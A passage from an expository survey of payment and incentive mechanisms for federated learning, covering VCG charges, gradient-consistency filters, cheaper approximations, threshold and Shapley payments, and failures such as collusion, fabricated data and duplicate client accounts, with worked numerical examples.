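To apply this test, the authority runs a filter that makes the smallest correction to each gradient that restores consistency with the earlier ones. It also checks that the costs reported at the end fit the gradients. If it finds any discrepancy $e_i$, the participant owes an additional

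$$\pi_i=k_f\,e_i+1 ,$$

where $k_f$ is the number of steps in each run. The 1 ensures that even a tiny discrepancy costs more than the tolerance, which is always below 1. The authority keeps the corrected gradients to itself and may begin filtering at a random step to save memory.

Participants can still do some harm by understating their costs by a constant, which leaves their gradients unchanged. The filter limits the constant because a convex function can't lie below its tangent. In the ten-client example, each of the nine majority clients could understate its loss at the outlier's leave-one-out model by up to 0.5. Together they could double the outlier's charge from 4.5 to 9. This would raise its overall loss to 49.5, still below the 50 it would have if it didn't join. Zhong and Angeli prove that such understatement can never exceed a participant's gain from joining by more than the tolerance.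 Calculating charges from gradients alone would prevent this harm.

These results depend on three assumptions. Costs must be strongly convex with bounded gradients. Participants must be selfish and malicious in the sense described above. They must also be cautious enough to avoid any strategy that could trigger the filter. Without this last assumption, a participant might switch functions, hoping the filter would not detect the switch at the points it observes.

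Zhong and Angeli illustrate the mechanism with four electric cars that share a power supply over 24 hours. Owners can misstate how much they care about a full battery, but each did best by reporting the true value. When the cars used different values in different runs, the one car whose payoff the paper reports did not benefit. In another test, one car understated its costs in the runs that determined the others' payments. This reduced the other three cars' payoffs, but the understating car's payoff fell faster because of the penalty. The runs had 300 steps, and the filter was active only from step 296.

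Applying the filter to federated learning would take a lot of computation. With 100 clients and 80 rounds per run, each client sends about 8,000 gradients over all the runs it joins, so the filter must track about 64 million pairs per client. It also needs access to each client's individual gradients, which rules out secure aggregation.

A more basic problem is that honest clients would often fail the test. Gradients from random batches of examples fluctuate, so even a client with a convex loss would send values that no single convex function could produce, and it would owe the penalty of at least 1. A neural network's loss isn't even convex. The server would have to tolerate some inconsistency, and a careful saboteur could keep its false reports within that tolerance.

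The theorems also cover only participants who choose their cost functions before the runs begin. Zhong and Angeli leave open what happens when participants watch their neighbours and change their functions between steps.

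## Cheaper rules that avoid a training run for every client

The payment runs are the main computational load of VCG charges, and the safeguards against false gradients add to it. A server without enough compute for them can estimate the leave-one-out models from gradients it already has, or use a payment rule that needs only one training run.

### Rebuilding the missing models from stored gradients

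Petcu and colleagues' M-DPOP algorithm shares work between the optimisations. Participants pass messages up a tree, and each message summarises the branch below it. When the algorithm removes one participant, it can reuse the messages from branches that don't contain that participant. In tests on structured problems, this saved up to 87 per cent of the additional computation.

Federated learning has no such separate branches, because after the first round every gradient is computed at a model that client $k$ has already influenced. Only the first round's gradients would be the same without client $k$.

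A server could ignore this and replay the training with client $k$'s gradients left out:

$$\tilde w_{-k}=w_0-\eta\sum_t\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{p_j}{1-p_k}\,g_j(w_t).$$

This takes no work from the clients, but the result can be far off. In the ten-client example, nine clients prefer 0 and the tenth prefers 10. If training starts at 0 and covers a tenth of the remaining distance in each of 80 rounds, the replay without the tenth client ends at −7, while the true leave-one-out model is 0. As the original model approaches 1, the nine clients keep sending gradients close to 1, and without the tenth client's −9 nothing cancels them. The error grows with more rounds of training.

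In each round, the server could instead compare the next model with and without client $k$'s gradient, and add up the differences in the other clients' losses. That sum also keeps growing, because the server charges the client again in every round for keeping the model at the same point.

A better approximation allows for the way the others' gradients would change as the model moved. Let $H$ be the curvature matrix of the others' weighted loss at the trained model. The charge is then approximately

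$$P_k\approx\frac{1}{2p_k}\,\nabla F_{-k}(w^o)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla F_{-k}(w^o),$$

which is exact when the losses are quadratic.

| Method | Tenth client's charge |
|---|---|
| Exact | 4.5 |
| Replay without its gradients | −216 |
| Sum of the differences in each round | 60.3 |
| Curvature formula | 4.5 |

For other losses, the error depends on how far the client moves the model. Suppose each of the nine clients has the loss $\tfrac12w^2+\tfrac14w^4$. The exact charge is 2.71 and the formula gives 1.96, which is 28 per cent too low. With 99 such clients, the exact charge is 0.488 and the formula gives 0.481, which is 1.4 per cent too low. The approximation is therefore most accurate in large federations, where calculating the exact payments would take the most computation.

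The matrix $H$ is difficult to use directly because it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Clients can multiply it by a vector with about as much computation as a few gradients take, but solving for $H^{-1}\nabla F_{-k}$ this way takes many rounds for each client. To save rounds, the server can estimate the curvature of the global loss once and use it for every charge. In the quadratic example, this makes the charge 10 per cent too low with ten clients and 1 per cent too low with a hundred. Neural networks are harder to handle because their loss can have zero or negative curvature in some directions.

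### One training run with occasional exclusions

A server can also learn what happens without a client by occasionally leaving it out of a single training run. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) introduced this idea in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, for auctions where each participant's private information is a single number, such as its cost per example. Their method randomly changes the bids with a small probability, runs the selection rule once, and sets payments that are correct on average. An earlier method also estimated payments by random sampling, but it needed one extra run of the rule for each participant.

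Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, extended the idea to VCG payments. For VCG charges in federated learning, it could work as follows:

1. The server leaves out each client independently with a small probability $\mu$ and trains one model with the rest.
2. Each client that took part pays the sum of the other participants' losses.
3. Each client that was left out receives the sum of the participants' losses, multiplied by $(1-\mu)/\mu$.

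Client $k$ takes part with probability $1-\mu$, regardless of which others do. The large multiplier in step 3 offsets how rarely the client is left out, so its average payment is $1-\mu$ times its VCG charge in a federation with those others. Reporting honestly is therefore its best strategy on average, and the server trains only one model.

In the ten-client example, the exact charge for each of the nine majority clients is about 0.06. If $\mu$ is 1 per cent and all the other clients take part, a majority client pays 44.5 with probability 99 per cent and receives 4,400 with probability 1 per cent. On average it pays about 0.06, but few clients would accept this gamble and few servers could fund it. Reducing $\mu$ to 0.1 per cent raises the chance that all ten clients take part from 90 to 99 per cent, but also raises the rare payout to 44,400.

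If the server has a forecast of the other clients' losses, perhaps from an earlier federation, it can make the gamble much smaller by subtracting the forecast from the sum of losses in steps 2 and 3. The average payment stays the same as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the client's own reports. With a forecast of 44, the majority client pays 0.5 or receives 44.

Wilkens and Sivan prove that their method and the earlier one make the best possible trade-off between outcome quality and the risk of large payments. That result assumes no special knowledge of the selection rule, so it doesn't rule out improvements from a good forecast. Unlike the VCG version above, the method of Babaioff and colleagues ensures that an honest participant never loses by taking part, whatever the random draw.

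Both methods use only outcomes that happen, which helps when the alternatives cannot be observed. Wilkens and Sivan give the example of machines that bid a price per hour while the scheduler estimates how long each job will take. If a machine disagrees with the estimates, standard payments based on them may no longer give it a reason to bid truthfully, but a single-call mechanism can use the measured time instead. A federated server that pays clients by the hour would face the same problem.

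A server that learns during training which clients are useful has a related problem, because it cannot observe what a rejected client would have contributed. Babaioff and colleagues study this problem in online advertising, where the seller has to learn how often users click on each advertisement. Over $T$ rounds, deterministic truthful mechanisms lose welfare of order $T^{2/3}$ compared with always showing the best advertisement. Their randomised mechanism reduces this loss to order $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million rounds falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

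The VCG version still requires an algorithm that finds the best outcome in a fixed range of outcomes, which may be random. Gradient training that stops early doesn't meet this requirement. The version in which each client reports a single number is much easier to satisfy because it requires only that the rule be *monotone*, meaning that a client never gets less work by asking for less money.

### Greedy selection and threshold payments

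The most common shortcut in federated auctions also uses a monotone rule. The server picks clients greedily, usually by a score such as data quality per unit of cost, and pays each winner the highest cost it could have claimed and still been chosen. Suppose a client offers 300 images at a cost of 6, or 0.02 per image, and the first rejected client asks for 0.03 per image. The server pays the winner 0.03 per image, or 9 in total. The server does all this before training, so the payments need no extra training runs.

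When the server can accept part of a client's data, the reward becomes

$$R_k=\hat c_k\,x_k(\hat c_k)+\int_{\hat c_k}^{\infty}x_k(u)\,du,$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the claimed cost per example and $x_k(u)$ is the number of examples the server would accept at a claim of $u$. The formula comes from a theorem that Roger Myerson proved for single-item auctions and that Archer and Tardos later generalised. Suppose the server would accept 100 images from a client at a cost of up to 3 cents each, 40 at up to 5 cents and none above that. If the client's cost is 2 cents, it receives 200 cents for its costs and another 180 cents from the integral.

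The threshold matters because the VCG formula can fail badly with a greedy rule. Suppose clients X, Y and Z each have a cost of 16, and the model has these values:

| Data accepted from | Value of the model | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 34 |
| Y or Z | 40 | 24 |
| X and one other | 65 | 33 |
| Y and Z | 80 | 48 |
| X, Y and Z | 80 | 32 |

A server that always adds the client with the largest gain picks X first and then stops, because another client would add 15 at a cost of 16. This gives a welfare of 34, although Y and Z together would have given 48. The VCG formula would then pay X only 34 − 48 + 16 = 2, far less than its cost, so X would do better to claim a high cost and be rejected. X can claim a cost of up to 26 and still be picked first, since above that the server would start with Y or Z. Paying X this threshold of 26 covers its cost and leaves it no reason to lie.

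So threshold payments give clients a reason to report truthfully, but they don't fix a poor selection of clients. They also deter lying about only one number. If a client can exaggerate its data quality as well, it may find it easier to lie than to earn a good score. The total payment can also exceed the value of the model, so a server with a fixed budget needs a selection rule designed to stay within it. A selection rule learned by a neural network may not be monotone, in which case no payments can make it truthful.

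### Payments between neighbours

The payments of Chen and Wang need no information about what would have happened without a client. Their clients have no server. Each one keeps its own copy of the model, $\theta_{i,t}$ in round $t$, and shares it with its neighbours. After each round, two neighbours compare how abruptly their models have changed direction or speed:

$$\Delta_{i,t}=\big\|\theta_{i,t+1}-2\theta_{i,t}+\theta_{i,t-1}\big\|^2 .$$

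If client $i$ has the larger value, it pays client $j$ the amount $C_t(\Delta_{i,t}-\Delta_{j,t})$, where $C_t$ is a price set in advance. Both neighbours know every number in the formula, so each can check the payment. Every payment goes from one client to another, so the budget balances exactly.

A model whose single parameter moves from 0 to 1 to 3 has a $\Delta$ of 1. If the parameter moves from 0 to 3 to 6, $\Delta$ is 0, although the parameter has moved further. Chen and Wang chose this measure because it is less sensitive to the normal progress of training than the plain distance between two models is.

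For convex losses, they prove that a client's total expected gain from manipulation stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, provided the other clients are honest. The step size shrinks as $t^{-v}$ and the permitted distortion as $t^{-r}$, and the limit is of order

$$\frac{v+r}{v+r-1}\,L_R\,\delta .$$

Here $L_R$ is the fastest rate at which a client's reward can change with the model, and $\delta$ is a tolerance the designer chooses. The sum $v+r$ must exceed 1, because the possible gains in successive rounds would otherwise add up without limit. A smaller $\delta$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires higher payments, which Chen and Wang acknowledge could discourage clients from taking part.

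The proof covers two kinds of manipulation: multiplying gradients by a factor of at least one, and adding noise with a mean of zero. It doesn't cover a client that adds the same vector to every gradient, as if all its data had shifted in one direction. This pulls the model towards a different result, but because the pull is steady, it adds very little to $\Delta$ after the first few rounds. The proof also excludes saboteurs, who could earn money by consistently sending very small gradients.

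In the tests on handwritten characters and Shakespeare's plays described earlier, the five clients formed a ring. Without payments, the manipulators gained from both adding noise and scaling, but a high enough price removed both incentives.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the accuracy comparison used a different price from the one in the proof. With the exponents chosen for the handwritten characters ($v=0.55$ and $r=0.51$), the price in the proof grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while the experimental price grows only as $t^{0.08}$. These exponents also make the fraction in the limit about 18, so the guarantee is weak unless $\delta$ is small.

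### Paying clients exactly what they contribute

When clients care only about reaching an accuracy target, a much simpler rule is enough. Procaccia and colleagues consider a server that decides how many examples each client must label, based on the clients' descriptions of their data. Since the cheapest plan, which VCG would require, is NP-hard to find, the server uses the approximate plan from their linear program and then pays

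$$R_k=c_k m_k+b_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ labels, $c_k$ is its known cost per example and $b_k$ is a constant that may be negative.

This *pay-what-you-contribute* rule is truthful. The payment cancels the client's cost, so its utility is $1+b_k$ if the model meets its target and $b_k$ if it doesn't. An honest description ensures that the plan meets the target, so an honest client gets $1+b_k$, and it can't get more by lying.

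In the earlier example with ten clients that each spend 0.2, the server pays 2 units in total, compared with 72 under a Groves payment with no free term. If it also charges each client a fixed fee of 0.2, it breaks even. But the fee can't depend on the client's own report or exceed what the client would spend on training alone. If the plan turns out to need twice as many examples, the server has to cover the other 2 units itself.

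Procaccia and colleagues also prove that, for two clients, a cleverer rule largely cannot reduce the payments. Suppose a client's report affects its payment only through the plan, and the plan has enough slack that one example more or less still meets every target. If the server paid more than the cost of an additional example, the client would choose a report that led to a larger $m_k$, and if it paid less, one that led to a smaller $m_k$. Only a payment equal to the cost plus a constant removes both incentives. For their linear program, they construct cases where this holds whenever both clients label at least $2|\mathcal H|\ln|\mathcal H|$ examples, which is about 14,000 with 1,000 candidate models.

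Under this rule, clients have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to be careful. A client that exaggerates how unusual its data are may cause the server to buy thousands of unnecessary examples, without losing anything itself. The rule's assumption that the server knows each client's costs matters even more. If a client could claim 0.03 per example when its cost is 0.02, it would profit on every example and want to label as many as possible. The rule therefore suits a platform that sets a fixed price for labelling or measures computing time itself, but not one that has to ask clients for their costs.

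### Prices instead of VCG payments

Prices can lead clients to the best outcome with a single optimisation, but they don't make clients report honestly. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares VCG with *shadow prices* for participants that share a task, such as suppliers delivering goods over congested roads. For every unit it delivers, each supplier receives a shadow price equal to the cost of meeting one more unit of demand, minus the cost of the congestion that the supplier's last unit causes for others.

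In one example, three suppliers must deliver 5 units between them. The first supplier has a cost of 2 per unit, plus a congestion cost. It receives a price of 13.5, delivers 2.17 units and makes a profit of 9.4. If it claims a cost of 1 per unit, the price stays the same but it delivers 2.5 units. Xie and colleagues report that its profit rises to 12.5, but they subtract the false costs instead of the true ones. The actual profit is 10.0, so lying raises the supplier's profit by about 0.6, not 3.1.

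The VCG payment would give an honest first supplier a profit of only 7.0. Shadow pricing pays for every unit at the rate of the last, most expensive one, just as the final gradient in the ten-client example overstated the harm done by the tenth client. In a larger simulation with four evenly placed suppliers, total payments under the two rules differed by at most 4 per cent, and either could be higher.

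Xie and colleagues argue that misreporting is difficult in complex networks. In their simulation, one of the four suppliers could profit by slightly raising its stated cost, while the other three had little to gain. When all four changed their stated costs at random in 30 trials, their profits didn't reliably increase. Random lies are a weak test, because a supplier that knew something about its competitors would choose its lie more carefully.

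Wang and Yen, in *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning*, apply prices to federations in which several servers share the same clients. A broker announces prices for data and processor speed, the servers and clients respond with bids, and the broker adjusts the prices until the bids settle. Clients never reveal their full cost functions, and the servers' payments cover the clients' rewards. With four servers and between four and twelve clients, the bids settled in three to eight rounds. For twelve clients, each round requires about 370 numbers, which is negligible compared with one model upload.

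All of this happens before training, and the simulations did not train any models. Each server values data with its own formula for how accuracy rises with the total amount of data, which assumes that clients' data are interchangeable. The claim that honest bidding is best also assumes that participants are *price-takers*, meaning they ignore the effect of their own bids on the next prices. This is reasonable when thousands of phones take part, but not when there are only four hospitals. Tanaka and colleagues' two producers, for example, were large enough to gain by restricting supply.

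### Shapley values

Many federations use the Shapley value to divide rewards. In the architecture that Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe, the server can use it to score contributions before a separate step converts the scores into money. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four fairness conditions: the shares add up to the total, clients that always contribute equally get equal shares, a client that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two separate tasks add up to the share for both together.

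None of these conditions is about honesty. In the three-client example from the section on rewards, the server accepts data from A and B but not from C, whose cost of 20 is too high. If the server divides the welfare of 45 by Shapley value, C still gets 8.2, because its data would be useful in some smaller groups. If C claims a cost of 16, the server still rejects its data, but C's share rises to 10.8, so C gains 2.7 by lying and doesn't have to deliver any data.

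Shapley values also take more computation than VCG payments. Calculating them exactly requires a model for every possible group of clients, so servers have to use sampling or other approximations.

### The rules compared

The table counts complete training runs, including the one that produces the model. Exact VCG charges are included for comparison.

| Rule | Training runs | Guarantee | Budget |
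|---|---|---|---|
| Exact VCG charges | $K+1$ | Truthful | Server keeps a surplus |
| Curvature formula | 1, plus rounds to measure curvature | Close to VCG when each client moves the model only a little | About the same surplus |
| Single-call VCG | 1 | Truthful on average, if training finds the best model | Surplus on average, with rare large payouts |
| Greedy selection with threshold payments | 1 | Truthful about costs, if selection is monotone | Server pays, with no automatic limit |
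| Payments between neighbours | 1 | Limited gain from scaling or noise, if others are honest and losses are convex | Exactly balanced |
| Pay what you contribute | 1 | Truthful about data, if costs are known | Server pays, but can charge fixed fees |
| Prices | 1 | Best outcome if clients are price-takers | Balanced in Wang and Yen's auction; outside money in Xie and colleagues' scheme |
| Shapley value | Up to $2^K-1$ | Fair by four conditions, but not truthful | Pays out the entire welfare |

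## Failures that accurate payments do not prevent

Even exact VCG payments only give a client a reason to report its costs or preferences honestly. They don't stop it from supplying worthless data, colluding with other clients or opening a second account.

### What a client knows about its own data

In the procurement example, clients A, B and C have costs of 10, 15 and 20. The server accepts data from A and B, expects a model worth 70, and pays them 18 and 28. Suppose A reports its cost honestly but knows that a faulty scanner has made its images useless. The model is then worth only 45, the same as one trained on B's data alone, and the server has paid 46 for it. If A had warned the server, it would have chosen B and C, and welfare would have been 37 instead of 20. But A would have received nothing, so it keeps quiet.

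This is a case of *interdependent values*, where one client's private knowledge changes what the model is worth to others. The proof that VCG is truthful does not cover this case, because it assumes that each participant can value every outcome using only their own information.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000) prove that changing the payment formula doesn't solve the problem. Their simplest theorem concerns information that affects others but not its owner. If A cares only about money, it has the same cost and the same aims whether its images are good or bad. Whatever the server offers for each possible report, A prefers the same report in both cases. The server therefore can't base its choice on the quality of A's images, although the best choice depends on that quality. This holds even if honesty only has to be each participant's best strategy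 on average when the others are honest, and even if the server can spend without limit.

A hospital that itself uses the model would also suffer from its own bad images. An efficient mechanism can then exist if a single number, such as the share of correct labels, sums up what the hospital knows, and if a rise in that number adds the most value for the hospital in the same outcomes where it adds the most value for the federation.

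With two such numbers, the condition is much stricter. Suppose the server must choose between models built on the hospital's adult records and on its child records, and only the hospital knows how reliable each set is. If a point of reliability in the child records is worth twice as much to the hospital as a point in the adult records, the same ratio must hold for all clients combined, which would be a coincidence.

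### Paying after the results are known

These results apply when payments depend only on what participants report before the outcome is chosen. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoids them by adding a second report. Participants first report what they know, and the mechanism chooses an outcome. They then learn how good the outcome is for them and report that, and the mechanism sets payments only after this second report.

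In the procurement example, the server could pay A the realised value of the model, minus B's cost and the best welfare available without A. If A's images are good, it receives 70 − 15 − 37 = 18, as before. If they are useless, the payment is 45 − 15 − 37 = −7, so A owes the server 7 on top of the 10 it spent on its data, and would do better to admit that the images are useless.

A now has to wait for its money, and it also bears the risk of failures it didn't cause. If the model performs poorly because a hospital changed its equipment after training, A loses money even though its images were good.

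The second report is also a weak point when the clients are the ones who experience the results. A client's report about its own results affects only what others pay or receive, so the client has no reason to prefer telling the truth, as Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*. Gradients in the payment phase have the same weakness. Mezzetti's approach does improve on VCG in one respect, because a generalised version always balances the budget, according to Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), who study trade between a buyer and a seller.

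Bergemann and colleagues replace the second report with data that the server collects itself, such as users' clicks on an advertisement. In their main example, two participants choose a number $x$, and participant $i$ has the loss $(x-\theta_i-\omega)^2$. The unknown fact $\omega$ matters to both, while $\theta_i$ is a private preference. In a federation, $\omega$ could be the right parameter for the average patient and $\theta_i$ the amount by which hospital $i$'s patients differ from it. Each participant also has private evidence $s_i$ about $\omega$. If the server later observes $\omega$ and puts it into the VCG formula, participant 1 expects to receive

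$$\big(\mathbb E[\omega\mid s_1,s_2]-\mathbb E[\omega\mid s_2]\big)^2-\tfrac14(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2 .$$

The first term rewards participant 1 for improving the estimate, and the second charges it for pulling the outcome towards its own preference. A hospital whose evidence moves the estimate by 3 and whose preference differs from the other participant's by 2 receives 9 − 1 = 8.

Honesty is then each participant's best strategy if the others are honest, even if it knows what they reported. In this example, a noisy estimate of $\omega$ does no harm if its errors average to zero, because the part of the payment that depends on the outcome is linear in the estimate. In other cases honesty may be only approximately optimal, but under some regularity conditions the possible gain from lying shrinks at essentially the same rate as the estimation error. If the error is inversely proportional to the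 square root of the number of observed results, a hundred times as many results reduce it by a factor of ten.

An advertising platform can observe clicks directly, but in a federation of hospitals, the results that would reveal $\omega$ are patients' outcomes, which the hospitals hold. The server would need an independent source of test cases, which federations often lack.

### Comparing a client's data with everyone else's

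The impossibility theorems assume that participants' private information is statistically independent. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would make some efficient mechanisms possible, though they warn that known methods may need unlimitedly large payments when the correlation is weak. Clients in a federation often have similar data, so a server can check one client's data against the rest without waiting for results.

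Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, design such a check. For data that consist of single numbers, the simpler of their two versions works as follows:

1. The server picks one value $T$ from the other clients' data.
2. It calculates what share of the client's values are no greater than $T$. It may first add some of the others' data to the client's, to make the two samples similar in size.
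3. It calculates the same share for the rest of the others' data.
4. The client's score is the squared difference between the two shares, and a lower score earns a higher reward.

If the shares are 48 and 50 per cent, the score is 0.0004. For text or images, the server repeats the calculation for hundreds of features that a neural network extracts and averages the results.

The other version starts from a known prior over possible distributions and makes the best prediction that the client's data allow. Honesty is then exactly optimal for each client if the others are honest. The simpler version limits the gain from lying to $\frac14\left(\frac1a+\frac1b\right)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two samples. This limit is weak because an honest client's expected score is already below it, and no score can be negative.

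In one experiment, each of 100 clients had 500 questions about Wikipedia articles, and one client doubled its data with questions written by a small language model. Its average score on the new measure rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011, which exposed the fabrication. With 1,000 flower photographs and 1,000 generated ones, the score rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Three standard statistical measures also exposed these fabrications. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, however, a client could improve its result on each standard measure, but not on the new one, by adding made-up answers.

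A score several times higher may still barely change a client's payment. In one application, Clinton and colleagues split a budget equally and pay each client its share multiplied by one minus its score. With a share of 1,000 and the scores from the first experiment, the fabricator would lose only 0.8. The server could magnify the scores, but honest clients' payments would then fluctuate more.

The paper also proposes a federated scheme without money, in which a client's score determines how much of the others' data the server uses for that client's model. Clinton and colleagues analyse it only in theory. On average, an honest client gets a benefit halfway between that of training alone and that of using everyone else's data, which is a lot to give up to deter fabrication. The formula can give a negative amount of data when a score is several times the average, a case the proof does not account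 for. The server also has to see the data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

The check's greatest limitation is that it assumes all clients' data come from the same distribution. For example, a children's hospital's genuine records would look more suspicious than invented records of adults. The check therefore works best when clients agree about the model, which is also when they have little need for VCG charges.

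A client could also change its data from one training run to another. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) treats the data submitted in each run as a bid and proposes *Truth-Shapley*, a version of the Shapley value that makes honest data the best bid according to the client's own beliefs, though it may not actually be the best.

### Rewarding agreement between updates

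A different check needs only the clients' updates or their models' predictions. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) compares either the labels that clients' models give to a public set of examples or the signs of the clients' updates, which show whether each parameter should rise or fall. A client's reward is how often it agrees with another client about the same parameter, minus how often its answer for one parameter matches the other client's answer for a different parameter.

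The subtraction removes agreement by chance. A client that always answers "rise" matches equally often in both comparisons, so it earns nothing on average. If rises and falls are equally likely and two honest clients are each right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of parameters, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and each earns the difference, 0.18. An earlier rule, correlated agreement, would pay a client just as much for reversing all its answers.

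The new rule makes honesty the best strategy under two conditions. First, matching answers must be more common than chance would predict, and every kind of mismatch must be less common. Second, fewer than half of the clients must be dishonest. In the example, if a fifth of the clients reversed their answers, an honest client's reward would fall to 0.108.

Witt and colleagues tested the rule on a production line for circuit boards, where five clients trained on 672 images and the one with poor data earned less. They also applied it to fine-tuning language models for general use, finance, medicine and programming. Clients earned between about 0.21 and 0.45 for honest updates, about zero for random ones, and between −0.37 and −0.46 for reversed ones. A client that replaced a quarter of its update with random values kept about half the honest reward. The reward for an outdated update fell with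 its age, but a client could still earn something for work done rounds earlier. Honest training is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers its cost, so the server has to pay enough for agreement.

The language-model tests divided the data evenly and at random, so they provide little evidence about clients with different data. In a test on handwritten digits with very uneven data, the first condition held for all pairs of clients, but the honest reward was only 0.039. If each client has data from only one class and no two clients share a class, the reward falls to zero even when all clients are honest. A hospital with the only examples of a rare disease could therefore earn the least even if it is the most useful member.

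The sign-based version also can't replace a VCG charge. Multiplying a gradient by ten changes none of its signs, so a client can exaggerate its gradient by any amount and keep the full reward. A server could use both, but it would need to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

### Collusion

Two clients can undermine VCG payments by colluding. In the procurement example, the server doesn't choose C, so C loses nothing by claiming a cost of 30 instead of 20. This lowers the best welfare without A from 37 to 30, and without B from 32 to 30. A's reward rises from 18 to 25 and B's from 28 to 30, which leaves the server with 15 instead of 24. A and B can share the extra 9 with C.

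An audit of C's costs wouldn't solve the problem, because C could achieve the same result by not bidding. The known upper limits on costs described earlier could make A's reward independent of C's bid, provided the limits are not so low that clients drop out.

Collusion can do even more damage when the server sets charges. Suppose two of ten equally weighted clients prefer 10, the other eight prefer 0, and charges are exact. The two outliers multiply their gradients by the same factor, both in training and in each other's payment runs.

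| Factor used by both | Model | Each outlier's own loss | Charge | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2 | 32 | 3.56 | 35.56 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 22.22 | 8.89 | 31.11 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 4.08 | 22.68 | 26.76 |
| 100 | 9.62 | 0.07 | 6.85 | 6.92 |
| 1,000 | 9.96 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With a factor of 1,000, the pair gets almost exactly the model it wants for very little money, and the loss of each of the other eight rises from 2 to nearly 50. Neither outlier pays much because the other would have moved the model nearly as far on its own. The consistency filter in DeVCG-G would not flag either outlier, since each uses the same false function in every run.

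The agreement is fragile, however. If both clients promise to exaggerate their gradients by a factor of 100 and one sends honest gradients instead, that client's overall loss falls to 0.27, while its partner pays 299. The server can also limit the length of gradients. A limit loose enough to leave honest outliers' gradients intact may still allow some exaggeration, and a tighter one also shortens the gradients of honest clients with unusual data.

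### One client with several accounts

A client that controls both accounts doesn't have to trust anyone. In the original example, nine clients prefer 0 and one prefers 10. If the outlier opens a second account and multiplies the gradients from both by 1,000, it moves the model to 9.96 and pays about 2 in total. Its overall loss, including payments, is also about 2, compared with 45 if it uses one account honestly.

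With rewards, a client may gain from a second account even if all its data are genuine and it states its costs correctly. Suppose it divides its data into halves 1 and 2. With one account its profit is $S^*-S^*_{-12}$, where $S^*_{-12}$ is the best welfare without either half. With two accounts it is $(S^*-S^*_{-1})+(S^*-S^*_{-2})$. Splitting therefore pays exactly when

$$S^*-S^*_{-1}>S^*_{-2}-S^*_{-12}.$$

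The left side is what half 1 adds to welfare when half 2 is present, and the right side is what it adds when half 2 is absent. Splitting is profitable if the halves are complements, meaning that each adds more to welfare when the other is present.

For example, suppose a client is the only supplier, each half of its data costs 10 to supply, and both halves together produce a model worth 70. With one account, the client receives 70. Suppose it instead splits the data evenly between two accounts. If neither half is worth anything alone, each account receives 50 + 10 = 60, so the server pays 120. If either half alone would produce a model worth 45, each account receives 50 − 35 + 10 = 25, for a total of 50, so the client does better with one account.

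Accuracy targets can make the two halves of one data set indispensable to each other, just as they can with clients. In a simple case described by Procaccia and colleagues, a learner reaches its target only if it has seen all $n$ equally likely points. If a data set contains each point once, neither half is enough without the other.

A client can profit from splitting its data across accounts even when the model's value has diminishing returns, as it does in the earlier example of greedy selection. Data sets X, Y and Z cost 16 each. The best choice is Y and Z, with a welfare of 48, but if either is missing, the best choice is X alone, with a welfare of 34. A client that owns both Y and Z makes a profit of 14 with one account and 28 with two. For splitting never to be profitable, diminishing returns must hold for the best welfare the server can attain when it chooses again from all the remaining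 offers.

A federation of hospitals can check who its members are. For open federations, Witt and colleagues suggest requiring clients to put down a stake, which they lose if they provably break the rules, or allowing only known participants to register. A stake discourages forged updates, but the server cannot prove that an owner has split genuine data between two clients, so the owner would get both stakes back. Restricting registration is more effective but excludes anonymous clients and their data.

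### The cost of taking part in payment runs

The charge formula includes prediction losses but not the computing time and electricity that clients use to calculate the payments. In the earlier federation of a hundred clients, half of whom prefer a high value and half a low one, calculating accurate charges took 15 payment rounds per client. Each client joined 99 runs and sent 1,485 gradients, compared with 80 in an 80-round training run. If the computing time and electricity for each gradient are equivalent to 0.001 units of loss, each client uses the equivalent of about 1.5 units in the payment phase, three times its charge of 0.495.

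The server could pay clients for this work, but in this example that would cost about 150 units, and the charges bring in only about 50. A flat fee would also overpay clients with cheap electricity and might not be enough for others. If the fee were paid per round, a client could earn more by sending gradients that prevent the run from passing its stopping test. A fixed fee per run avoids this, but clients would still be tempted to send old gradients instead of computing new ones.

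### Clients who compete outside the federation

Two banks that train a fraud detector together may also compete for customers, so each can gain when the model works badly for the other. A VCG charge makes a client pay for the full harm it does to others, but a client that competes with them recovers some of that amount as profit.

If the outlier in the ten-client example gained half of what the other nine lost, it would do best by doubling its gradients, which more than triples the harm to them. Charging it 1.5 times the harm would make honesty its best choice again, but the server would need to know how much the outlier gained to set that rate. At the same rate, a client with no competitors would do best by shrinking its gradients by a third. A competitor may also decline to join to keep its data from improving its rivals' models.

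In principle, VCG can account for rivalry if clients include it in their reported preferences. But how much a rival's better model hurts a bank depends on the rival's costs and plans, which the bank doesn't know. Values are then interdependent again, and Jehiel and Moldovanu use competing firms as one of their examples. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) addresses the same combination of interdependent values and externalities in matching buyers with sellers. It finds that VCG can't be applied directly and constructs a two-stage mechanism instead.

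A 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues examines honesty among competitors who learn together. According to Clinton and colleagues, when participants in that study estimate a mean, they can misreport only by adding a number to their true values. Even if participants reported their rivalry honestly, the server would have to decide whether to count one bank's gain from another's undetected fraud as welfare. If it did, it might prefer a less accurate model.
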